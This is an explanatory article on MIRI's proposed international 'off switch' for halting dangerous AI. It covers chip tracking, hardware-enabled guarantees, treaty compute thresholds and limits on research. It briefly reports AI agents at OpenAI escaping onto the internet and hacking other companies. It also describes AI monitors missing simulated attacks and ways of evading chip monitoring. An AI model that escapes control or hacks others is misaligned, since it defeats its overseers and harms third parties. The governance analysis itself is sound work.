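# MIRI's off switch for AI and the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI activities

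## What an off switch is and why MIRI wants one

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, is a short research paper on what governments would need to stop the development and use of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. They presented the paper at a workshop on technical AI governance at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning in Vancouver. Its only version is dated 13 July 2025.

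*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists 35 technical measures, called interventions. It grades each for technological readiness (how close it is to being technically usable) and marks which of five plans for stopping dangerous AI would depend on it. The authors based the grades on their own judgement, without running experiments, and call them "preliminary best estimates". Three of the five plans come from other writers, who have not necessarily endorsed the authors' interpretation of them. On its page for the paper, MIRI describes the ideas as "relatively nascent" and hopes that others will build on them.

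Most of the interventions act on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Training builds a model by adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, using a very large body of data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations it performs. Post-training then refines the model, for example so that it follows instructions or works through harder problems. Inference is running the model, whether to answer a user or to take each step of an AI agent's task. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help.

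*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda published two months before the workshop paper, gives three reasons why compute attracts so much attention: large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count, advanced training needs many of them, and their supply chain is concentrated. Barnett and Scher warn that better methods could reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires, and that more countries could learn to make the chips.

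### Off switch, halt, pause and emergency shutdown

The workshop paper describes what MIRI elsewhere calls an off switch as "the capability for a coordinated halt". In the second footnote of its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI asks AI laboratories and governments to plan ahead, set up international controls on compute "sufficient for halting the development of any dangerous AI development activity", and have a streamlined process for using them. A year later, Barnett and Scher widened the definition. Their off switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority could use to stop all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could also have levels, so that governments could stop only some activities or stop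 them for a shorter time.

A halt is a worldwide, enforced stop to dangerous AI development and deployment, which governments could bring about by using the off switch. It would last years or longer, until researchers can show that it is safe to continue. Governments might have an off switch for decades without using it. Barnett and Scher also describe a halt without an off switch, in which the US government becomes alarmed by its own project to build advanced AI and hurriedly stops it.

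Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, uses "off switch" to mean the ability to impose strict limits on the most powerful general AI systems if the political will exists. The name is easy to misunderstand. "Branding is hard," Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, and he explained that building an off switch would not mean shutting down all AI.

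A company's own pause is much weaker, because it binds one developer and that developer can end it. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic promised to pause development that it could not make safe. In 2026 it dropped the promise, arguing that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead, as the MIRI campaign site *Do not accept* records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But in a sequel of 30 November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The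 American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the slowdown would probably have to be international. This case for a halt over a pause depends on how long one thinks the safety problem will take to solve.

An emergency shutdown is narrower in another way, because it targets a system that is doing harm now, such as a rogue AI running in a particular data centre. Barnett and Scher count this ability as part of the off switch and place it first in a sequence, followed by a pause of months or years and then a long moratorium. They think emergency measures alone would not be enough, because the field would understand its systems no better after the crisis than before it.

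### What the authorities would have to be able to stop

Barnett and colleagues group the restrictions in a halt by the stage of AI development they affect. Restricting training prevents people from creating new dangerous models. The usual tool is a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which the law bans a training run or requires approval for it. Restricting inference limits what people do with existing models, including letting them do AI research without control. Restricting post-training prevents people from making existing models more dangerous.

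These capacities are not interchangeable. For example, suppose a company finishes training a model and then discovers that the model can give expert help with biological weapons. A compute threshold would not help, because training is already over. Barnett and colleagues accept that governance would then have to concentrate on inference, and that measures specific to training would matter less.

How well that works depends on where the weights are. If the company has the only copy, in data centres that inspectors know about, the authorities can switch the machines off or permit only approved work. If someone has stolen the weights, or the company has published them, people can run the model on suitable chips anywhere, and Barnett and colleagues describe preventing its use then as "very challenging". Post-training is a problem in both cases because it usually takes much less compute than the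 original training, so it can fall below a threshold that lawmakers set with the original training in mind.

Inference can also improve training. A model that is good at AI research can help find methods that need less compute, which lets developers train more capable models under a fixed limit. Training thresholds alone would therefore probably become less effective over time, most quickly where the government did not restrict inference.

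This case was no longer remote by the second half of 2026. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), two senior figures at MIRI and a co-author, report that AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet that spring and were hacking other companies by July. Governments that started building an off switch now would need the inference controls from the beginning.

### The argument for building it early

MIRI does not expect governments to agree to a halt today. Barnett and Scher write that the consensus and political will are missing, and they ask only that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Their case rests on four premises of unequal strength.

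Barnett and colleagues give four reasons governments might come to want a halt: loss of control over AI systems, misuse by malicious actors, war, and an extreme concentration of power. MIRI's estimate of the danger is far above what most people would accept. *The Problem*, its 2025 introductory essay, puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The first reader to comment on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy put the chance below 20% and called it premature to shut down a field based on informal arguments that yield no testable predictions. But even a government that thought the risk was 5% might want to be able to stop, particularly if an accident changed its mind overnight. The disagreement over probability matters much more for when to use the switch than for whether to have one.

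One argument for starting early is that the means of halting AI take time to build, but the evidence for this is mixed. Of the 35 interventions, Barnett and colleagues grade 15 as facing no technological hurdles, 12 as needing significant effort, and 8 as lacking even working prototypes. They add that tracking chips gets harder the longer governments wait, because more chips leave the factories. This supports an early start on chip tracking and on the 8 interventions without prototypes. The 15 with no technological hurdles face legal and political obstacles, and a determined government might move quickly on them. Barnett and Scher suppose that building an off switch would take "months or more", and they list as an open question which parts must be started well in advance and which could be built at short notice.

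Barnett and Scher say directly that building the switch does not commit anyone to using it, and logically they are right. But it would restrict developers from the first day, even if a halt never came, because MIRI's description of creating an off switch includes requiring advanced AI work to take place in a limited number of monitored and secured locations. In this respect the switch is more like a safety inspectorate, which has running costs and powers of its own, than an insurance policy that goes unused until something goes wrong.

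People who disagree about the risk of extinction can all support an off switch, because it would also help with smaller problems. MIRI's examples are a wave of misinformation from bots during a public health emergency, and AIs stuck in loops that flood the internet with traffic. In either case someone would want to turn off particular systems, and without preparation, disputes over jurisdiction would stall the response. Barnett and Scher also cite terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

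Something close to a test of this premise came in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and refers to an "option to buy time". Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories build the systems that MIRI wants stopped, and they asked for some of the same tools. But they wanted those tools to set the pace of one kind of development, and four months later Amodei rejected a pause outright. MIRI can fairly say that many people share its wish for an option, but it cannot count the signatories as supporters of a halt.

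All of this depends on whether rival states would ever cooperate. Barnett and Scher list political feasibility among the assumptions readers are most likely to dispute. They cite as precedents the treaty banning biological weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but concede that such precedents mostly concern technologies with modest short-term benefits. AI will be extremely useful to economies and armies well before the point at which MIRI would halt it.

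### Abuse by governments

The tools needed to enforce a halt could be abused. The catalogue includes tracking the location of key researchers, monitoring their computers, and espionage. A government able to shut down every dangerous AI project could choose to shut down only those of its rivals and critics. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development" in their impact statement. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, supports international tools but warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

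Barnett and Scher of MIRI reply that a jointly built switch, under a treaty with the same duties for every party, carries less risk of authoritarian control than other ways of reaching a halt, particularly one in which the United States wins the race to advanced AI and then imposes a halt on everyone else. They also see no safe way to reach superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) without some coordinated control, so they see the choice as one between kinds of control. Barnett and colleagues add that governments that wait until dangerous AI is in use will have to intrude much further, if they can act at all.

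The last point is persuasive because a model is much harder to govern once it has been trained, but the comparison is less so. Barnett and Scher rate four futures by their risk of a bad "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship. They give the off switch and halt a middling rating, the same as for today's light regulation and for a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Only the American project does worse. By their ratings, the off switch's advantage over light regulation and the standoff lies in the other dangers they score (loss of control, misuse and war). The agenda lists how to protect the switch against an illegitimate seizure of power as an open research question, with one reference to earlier work. A treaty with equal duties is a sensible place to begin, but it does not settle who controls the switch.

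### An option proposed by people who want it used

MIRI was founded to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within a few years it turned to working on how to make such AI safe. By the end of 2020 it judged that its latest research push had largely failed. In early 2024, its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would now come before research, with the goal of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Where the will for a moratorium was lacking, MIRI considered an off switch the best objective. It wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan looked worse. MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, arguing that the organisation's strength was research and that substantial regulation was not a good bet for the next one to three years.

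In the communications strategy that followed in May, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and called the off switch the "less dramatic request" to make in the meantime. MIRI kept this preference for a shutdown in its *Summary* (2026) of the research agenda, where the only future it finds acceptable is one in which humanity builds the switch "and then likely uses it".

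So the option is not neutral, and MIRI has never hidden this. The agenda represents the views of MIRI's technical governance team, not of the whole organisation. The lack of neutrality does not make the proposal wrong, but it matters because Barnett and Scher leave open when to press the switch and how to balance false alarms against fatal delay. Someone who thinks extinction is the default outcome will strike that balance very differently from someone who mainly fears terrorism. Sceptics who like the idea of having an off switch would do well to settle the rule for using it before they help to build it.

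The campaign has become much more public since 2025. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) told its donors that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. A draft treaty followed. In March 2026, MIRI (2026) welcomed a US congressman's plan for a domestic bill on keeping AI controllable, but insisted that international coordination was necessary. On its volunteer page, MIRI now calls for "an urgent, international pause on frontier AI development" and asks readers to contact their representatives and pledge to march in Washington.

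The march is a change of course for MIRI, which in 2024 had ruled out investing in protests and demonstrations because it said they did not play to its strengths, though some of its staff took part as individuals. Soares was in the coalition behind a San Francisco march on three AI companies in March 2026. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people at that march. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, the organisers will set a date for the Washington march only if 100,000 people pledge, because a small march can send the wrong message. The counter on the page has shown 1,056 pledges, about 1% of that number.

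MIRI's newest effort, from November 2026, is the *Do not accept* campaign, a film and a sign-up page that present the risks of AI as terms and conditions that the public never agreed to. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, rcc (2026) objected that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. The campaign asks visitors to refuse the companies' terms, but it doesn't ask them to support an off switch. The idea is still present indirectly in the small print, which cites MIRI's work on verifying international agreements among the sources for the item on why companies say they cannot stop.

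## Finding, limiting and monitoring AI chips

MIRI's work on verifying international agreements uses three example goals, two of which are knowing where chips are and checking that nobody is using them for large-scale training. Barnett and colleagues also make chips the main point of control, and 18 of their 35 interventions act on them. Chips are easy to detect and count, and Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments can stop companies from selling them to particular buyers.

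A government that wants to know how many AI chips exist can start with a short list of companies, because few can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to produce the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

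### What the readiness grades mean

The grades are high (no technological hurdles), medium (significant effort still needed) and low (no working prototype, and important parts still undefined). The 18 chip measures received 7 of the 15 high grades, 6 of the 12 medium and 5 of the 8 low.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Track shipments; inspect data centres periodically; monitor data centres continuously | Move chips into declared data centres | On-chip location tracking |
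| Manufacturing | Watch for new chip plants; verify that plants have shut down | Restrict equipment and materials; inspect plants | Verify that new chips contain the required mechanisms |
| Use | Set compute thresholds; monitor or restrict use at the data centre | Set capability thresholds; decide which data centres to monitor; build inference-only chips | Monitor through on-chip mechanisms; monitor through software; monitor or restrict consumer hardware |

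The grades reflect technical readiness and don't account for political feasibility. Inspection is graded high because no technical obstacle prevents a Chinese inspector from counting chips in a Texas data centre, although neither government has agreed to such inspections. Most of the measures that are ready require people on site or access to company records. The devices that could make a halt less intrusive are among the measures that aren't ready yet.

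### Finding the chips

The simplest way to find AI chips is for governments to demand chipmakers' and distributors' records of past shipments and reports of new ones. Inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. MIRI thinks inspections could start almost immediately with current technology. Moving scattered chips into a few registered sites would take longer, partly because those sites might need more room.

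Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100, the Nvidia chip that MIRI uses as its unit of computing power, draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see the transmission lines. A state could build the data centre inside a mountain and generate the power there, but it would need about one tanker of diesel a day for 10,000 chips, or 20 for 200,000, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

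Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Smuggling also makes sales records less reliable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much compute as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen.

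A chip that could prove its location would help here. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key stored inside, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

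MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and use it to fake a chip's location, for example by answering location checks from a computer in a permitted country while the chip runs somewhere else.

### Controlling manufacture

Chip plants, known as fabs, are large, expensive and few. Satellite images and electricity records can show whether someone is building a new fab or has closed an old one, and Barnett and colleagues grade both kinds of check as high. Inspecting a working fab is harder, because inspectors must confirm that it makes only authorised designs, or no more than an agreed number of chips. Verifying that new chips contain governance mechanisms gets a low grade because no one has yet built mechanisms worth installing.

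The medium grade for restricting equipment and materials looks slightly cautious. Exports of ASML's EUV machines are already restricted, and Ansari rates equipment restrictions as usable now. Each machine is the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons, so it is much harder to smuggle than a box of chips. A complete system of production controls would still need more work.

The draft treaty would have inspectors follow each AI chip from the fab through packaging and assembly to a registered data centre. Any plant whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty is stricter about sales of chipmaking equipment than about sales of chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that joined, built up its own chip industry and then left could go on producing chips for many years.

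### Monitoring what the chips do

Some of the eight measures on use are rules for deciding what to monitor. Setting a compute threshold is technically easy, but choosing the right number is difficult. A capability threshold would be closer to what governments care about, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Inspectors could measure a data centre's power draw, heat and network traffic. The operator would keep logs of what the chips ran, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work on trusted machines to check the logs. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training has needed much faster connections than inference. Barnett and colleagues group such measures with kill switches for chips and give the group a high grade.

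That grade is too generous for most of what it covers. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari also cites research in which large-scale training used a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, so limiting bandwidth may not prevent such training for long. MIRI itself lists classifying chip activity when an operator is determined to cheat as an unsolved problem. Authorities can cut the power to a data centre they control, but they cannot yet reliably let permitted work continue while blocking the rest. Where inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the draft treaty requires the chips to be switched off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off.

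Software monitoring gets a low grade, and Barnett and colleagues note that it may be easier to subvert than other methods. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable today, but they are only reliable if the provider is honest, and they do not cover chips that a developer owns and runs.

MIRI grades chips that can run models but not train them efficiently as medium. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI thinks a determined state might be able to train models on them, so a halt would need chips built specifically to prevent training.

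Controls on consumer hardware, such as gaming chips, are neither ready nor wanted. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt personal computers from monitoring unless dangerous models have already spread or need very little compute. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring them is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable".

### How a hardware-enabled mechanism would work

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports or limits how it is used. One detailed design is the flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describe its parts, which would work together roughly as follows:

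1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor, and a private key.
2. The guarantee processor collects data from the AI chip. For example, it can count the operations in a training run.
3. It checks the result against a rule, such as a limit on total FLOP, and uses the key to sign a certificate that the run complied.
4. The owner gives the certificate to an inspector, who can check the signature without seeing the model or the training data.
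5. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a sensor triggers a circuit that wipes the key, after which the chip can no longer sign anything. The manufacturer can also set the circuit to blow microscopic fuses and destroy the chip.

In this form the mechanism only reports, but engineers could also program the guarantee processor to enforce rules on the AI chip. In other designs, a chip keeps working only while an authority renews its signed licence. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. That would be a literal off switch, and it would give whoever issued the licences enormous power over other countries. The tamper response in a flexHEG avoids part of this problem, because its designers separate it from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

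The low grade for these mechanisms is still accurate. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip counting of operations as needing research and development, and cited an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about existing chips. They think engineers could retrofit them within one or two years of having a design, provided governments already know where the chips are. A government that wanted a halt in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors instead.

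How secure the enclosure must be depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects companies to attack mainly through software, and existing security features can largely stop these attacks. A state could take a chip apart in a laboratory, but not thousands of them. The greater danger is that a state plants a flaw at the design stage or in the factory, which would then be in every chip of a production run. Ansari concludes that the enclosure doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

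### Thresholds and the 16-chip limit

The draft treaty combines limits on training with a limit on unmonitored chips. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance notice, access to the code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. Developers can give an existing model no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. These limits are strict, because the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

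Nobody can count the operations in a data centre they do not know about. The treaty therefore also bans groups of chips outside monitored facilities if they have more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. MIRI later added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s.

One can check how well the two limits fit together. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they use half of this capacity. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second.

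- To reach 10^24 FLOP they need 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.
- To reach 10^22 FLOP they need 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about two weeks.

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast, and so get two years and 7.3 days.

A small unmonitored cluster is therefore of little use for breaking the ban, but its owner could use it to avoid the approval rule, passing 10^22 FLOP within a month undetected. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. The limit would have to be lowered if better methods made such models dangerous.

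The treaty's timetable for finding clusters follows the same arithmetic. These are the times with 8-bit operations, next to the date by which Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered every cluster of that size:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
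| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Authorities would find clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer at about the time each could complete a banned run, leaving little margin for delay. The treaty's text is more demanding than this table, giving governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, although according to its appendix the smallest would take up to two years.

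A cheat could also divide one training run among many small sites. By the 16-bit arithmetic above, 100 sites with 16 chips each would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks if the connections between them caused no delay. Real internet connections would slow the training, perhaps by a lot. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that a cheat is "highly unlikely" to keep such an operation secret. It argues that the initial search for existing chips would leave few to hide, technicians who visited the sites could report them, and an inspection of one site might reveal its links to the others.

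That confidence is reasonable for a frontier-scale model, which MIRI says would take tens of thousands of sites. It is less justified for a training run just above the ban's threshold, which might need only hundreds. Fewer technicians would know about such a run, and the first search is most likely to miss clusters of this size.

### Chip tracking in law and in products

Of the low grades that Barnett and colleagues gave, the one for on-chip location tracking is now the most outdated. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia H100s. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no new science, and still classes the tamper-resistant hardware version as research. Barnett and colleagues had the hardware version in mind, so a low grade is still defensible for tracking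 used against a state that holds the chips, but medium would now be fairer for catching smugglers.

Ansari's taxonomy of 20 mechanisms is otherwise only a partial check on the MIRI grades. Ansari agrees with Barnett and colleagues that data-centre inspections are ready and on-chip monitoring is not, but worked from published literature and cites their grades as part of the evidence on both points.

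The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as first introduced in the House of Representatives, would have required location verification on advanced chips within 180 days. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and is looser about the method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that on-site audits could satisfy this version without any pings. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but quotes the bill's text. The audits need only be "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

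The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law still considers location verification unreliable at scale and warns that it could create new security holes. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a government backdoor in which a researcher found a serious flaw in 1994.

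By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet released the final text.

Even if it passes, the Act would provide only a small part of an off switch. The committee's version covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it leaves out chips that American developers use in the United States. It also doesn't require any means of turning a chip off. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch. The Act would still get companies used to checking where chips are, which they would need to do in a halt.

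### China's own chips

American law can require location checks in chips that American companies sell, but not in chips that Chinese companies design and make. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain, and Ansari treats its growth as a threat to the whole approach. The experts Ansari cites disagree about how advanced it is. One calls Chinese manufacturing "generations behind" in areas such as EUV lithography, while another finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs.

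Export controls may be speeding this up. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls push the rival country to develop its own technology faster. Beijing already sees the American measures as hostile. In July, when lawmakers were seeking to add the three bills to the defence bill, it denounced the US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

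A halt would depend more on China's cooperation if Chinese fabs made more of the world's advanced chips. As long as nearly all advanced chips depend on TSMC and ASML, the United States and its allies can limit the supply without China's agreement. Chips from Chinese fabs would be outside those controls, and outsiders could count them reliably only with access to the fabs and to the sales records of makers such as Huawei. The draft treaty would provide both kinds of access, but only if China joined. Ansari estimates that the strongest on-chip mechanisms could take about as long to develop and spread as the present concentration of chipmaking will last. Fab inspections don't require new chips, so governments could negotiate them first.

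## Controlling models, research and emergencies

Any system of chip controls would miss some chips. The other 17 interventions that Barnett and colleagues list would limit what people could do with those chips. Seven monitor AI developers, six keep models and methods from spreading, and four restrict research.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching developers | Mandatory reporting of capabilities; outside evaluation of models; whistleblowers; espionage | Inspections of safety and security practices; in-house auditors | Automated auditors |
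| Limiting proliferation | Controlled access for selected users; limits on open release | Securing model weights; securing research secrets | Models that run only on particular hardware; models that resist fine-tuning |
| Restricting research | Tracking key researchers; rules telling models not to speed up AI research | Defining and banning dangerous research; monitoring researchers' work | None |

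Eight of the 17 have a high grade, mostly because they depend on laws and people and need no new technology.

### Watching developers

Governments can't learn what a model can do by counting chips, so they need developers to report their models' capabilities and outsiders to test them. Both measures have a high grade, but outside evaluators still depend on the company they are evaluating. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. This reason would be stronger in a halt, since governments would also want to keep methods that speed up AI development secret. Evaluators would probably have to give their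 evidence to inspectors in private.

In-house auditors would see more. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Barnett and colleagues would require something similar of AI developers. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about the same access as its own risk teams. This is close to what MIRI wants, but Anthropic's plan is voluntary and the company could abandon it.

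Automated auditors are AI systems that would monitor development and tell inspectors only about violations, which would protect trade secrets. Their low grade still looks right, given an Anthropic test that Scribner (2026) reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The test ran AI monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

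Whistleblowers and spies matter most when chip control is incomplete, because they can expose a project whose chips nobody has found. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does, and offering asylum to them and their families. These incentives would work less well against a project in which AI did most of the research, since fewer people would know about it.

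### Limiting proliferation

Hidden chips are more dangerous if their owner can get a powerful model. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own machines and letting only approved users send requests to the model. They must also protect the weights from theft, but Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Research secrets are even harder to protect, because many are small enough for an employee to remember.

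The two measures with low grades would help after a model's weights leak. One is to build models that run only on particular hardware, so that stolen weights would be of little use elsewhere. The other is to build models that resist fine-tuning, the further training that can give a model dangerous new abilities. Neither technique has a working prototype by MIRI's standard.

Developers, many of them Chinese, published the weights of strong models in 2026. Governments cannot recall these files, and no one can make every copy resistant to fine-tuning. Better security and limits on release can protect only the models that companies have not yet published.

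These releases also make chip control more important. Scher writes that anyone who wanted to automate banned research would probably need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. Once such a model is public, they would need only the chips, and fine-tuning takes few of them. By the 16-bit calculation in the previous section, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could fine-tune a published model with 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks.

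The measures against proliferation are still worthwhile while the most capable models remain closed. But public models will probably keep improving until a halt begins, so a later halt would have to deal with more dangerous ones.

### Why MIRI wants to restrict research

Restricting research is the most contested part of MIRI's proposal. Scher and colleagues themselves call it "controversial and normally a bad idea" but argue that it is necessary.

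They argue that AI becomes more capable when developers use more compute or find better methods, so if governments limited only compute, progress would continue through methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) strongly supports this premise. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better methods have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

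The next premise is that methods improve quickly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold. The draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires no approval below 10^22, a hundredfold difference. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls a hundredfold in log 100 ÷ log *r* years. The same formula, with 16 in place of 100, gives the time before governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to a single chip to keep the same control over capabilities.

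| | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| What needs 10^24 FLOP today needs only 10^22 | after 4.2 years | after 2.6 years |
| The limit of 16 H100s must fall to one | after 2.5 years | after 1.5 years |

At these rates, anyone could train today's 10^24 FLOP models without approval within a few years. Kaplan's figure leads to a similar result. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times over the treaty's limit, so developers could match the resulting model within that limit after the same 4.2 or 2.6 years. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which MIRI wants to avoid.

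Scher and colleagues add that single advances can be much larger than the average. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar advance during a halt would cut the compute needed for a 10^24 FLOP training run to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps with little warning. Someone might also find an alternative to deep learning, the approach behind current AI, that needs far less compute. This is speculative, but compute thresholds would offer little protection if it happened.

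The calculation's weakest assumption is that methods would improve as fast during a halt as they do now. Researchers currently have huge numbers of chips for experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limits on compute would by themselves slow the search for better methods. Scher also cites evidence that the benefits of several major advances depend on the scale of training, which means small experiments would not always reveal them. Even at half the threefold rate on a logarithmic scale, the hundredfold drop would take only about eight years. MIRI wants to be able to keep a halt going for decades, and its argument is strong for a halt of that length but much weaker for one lasting two or three years.

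### Objections to the research limits

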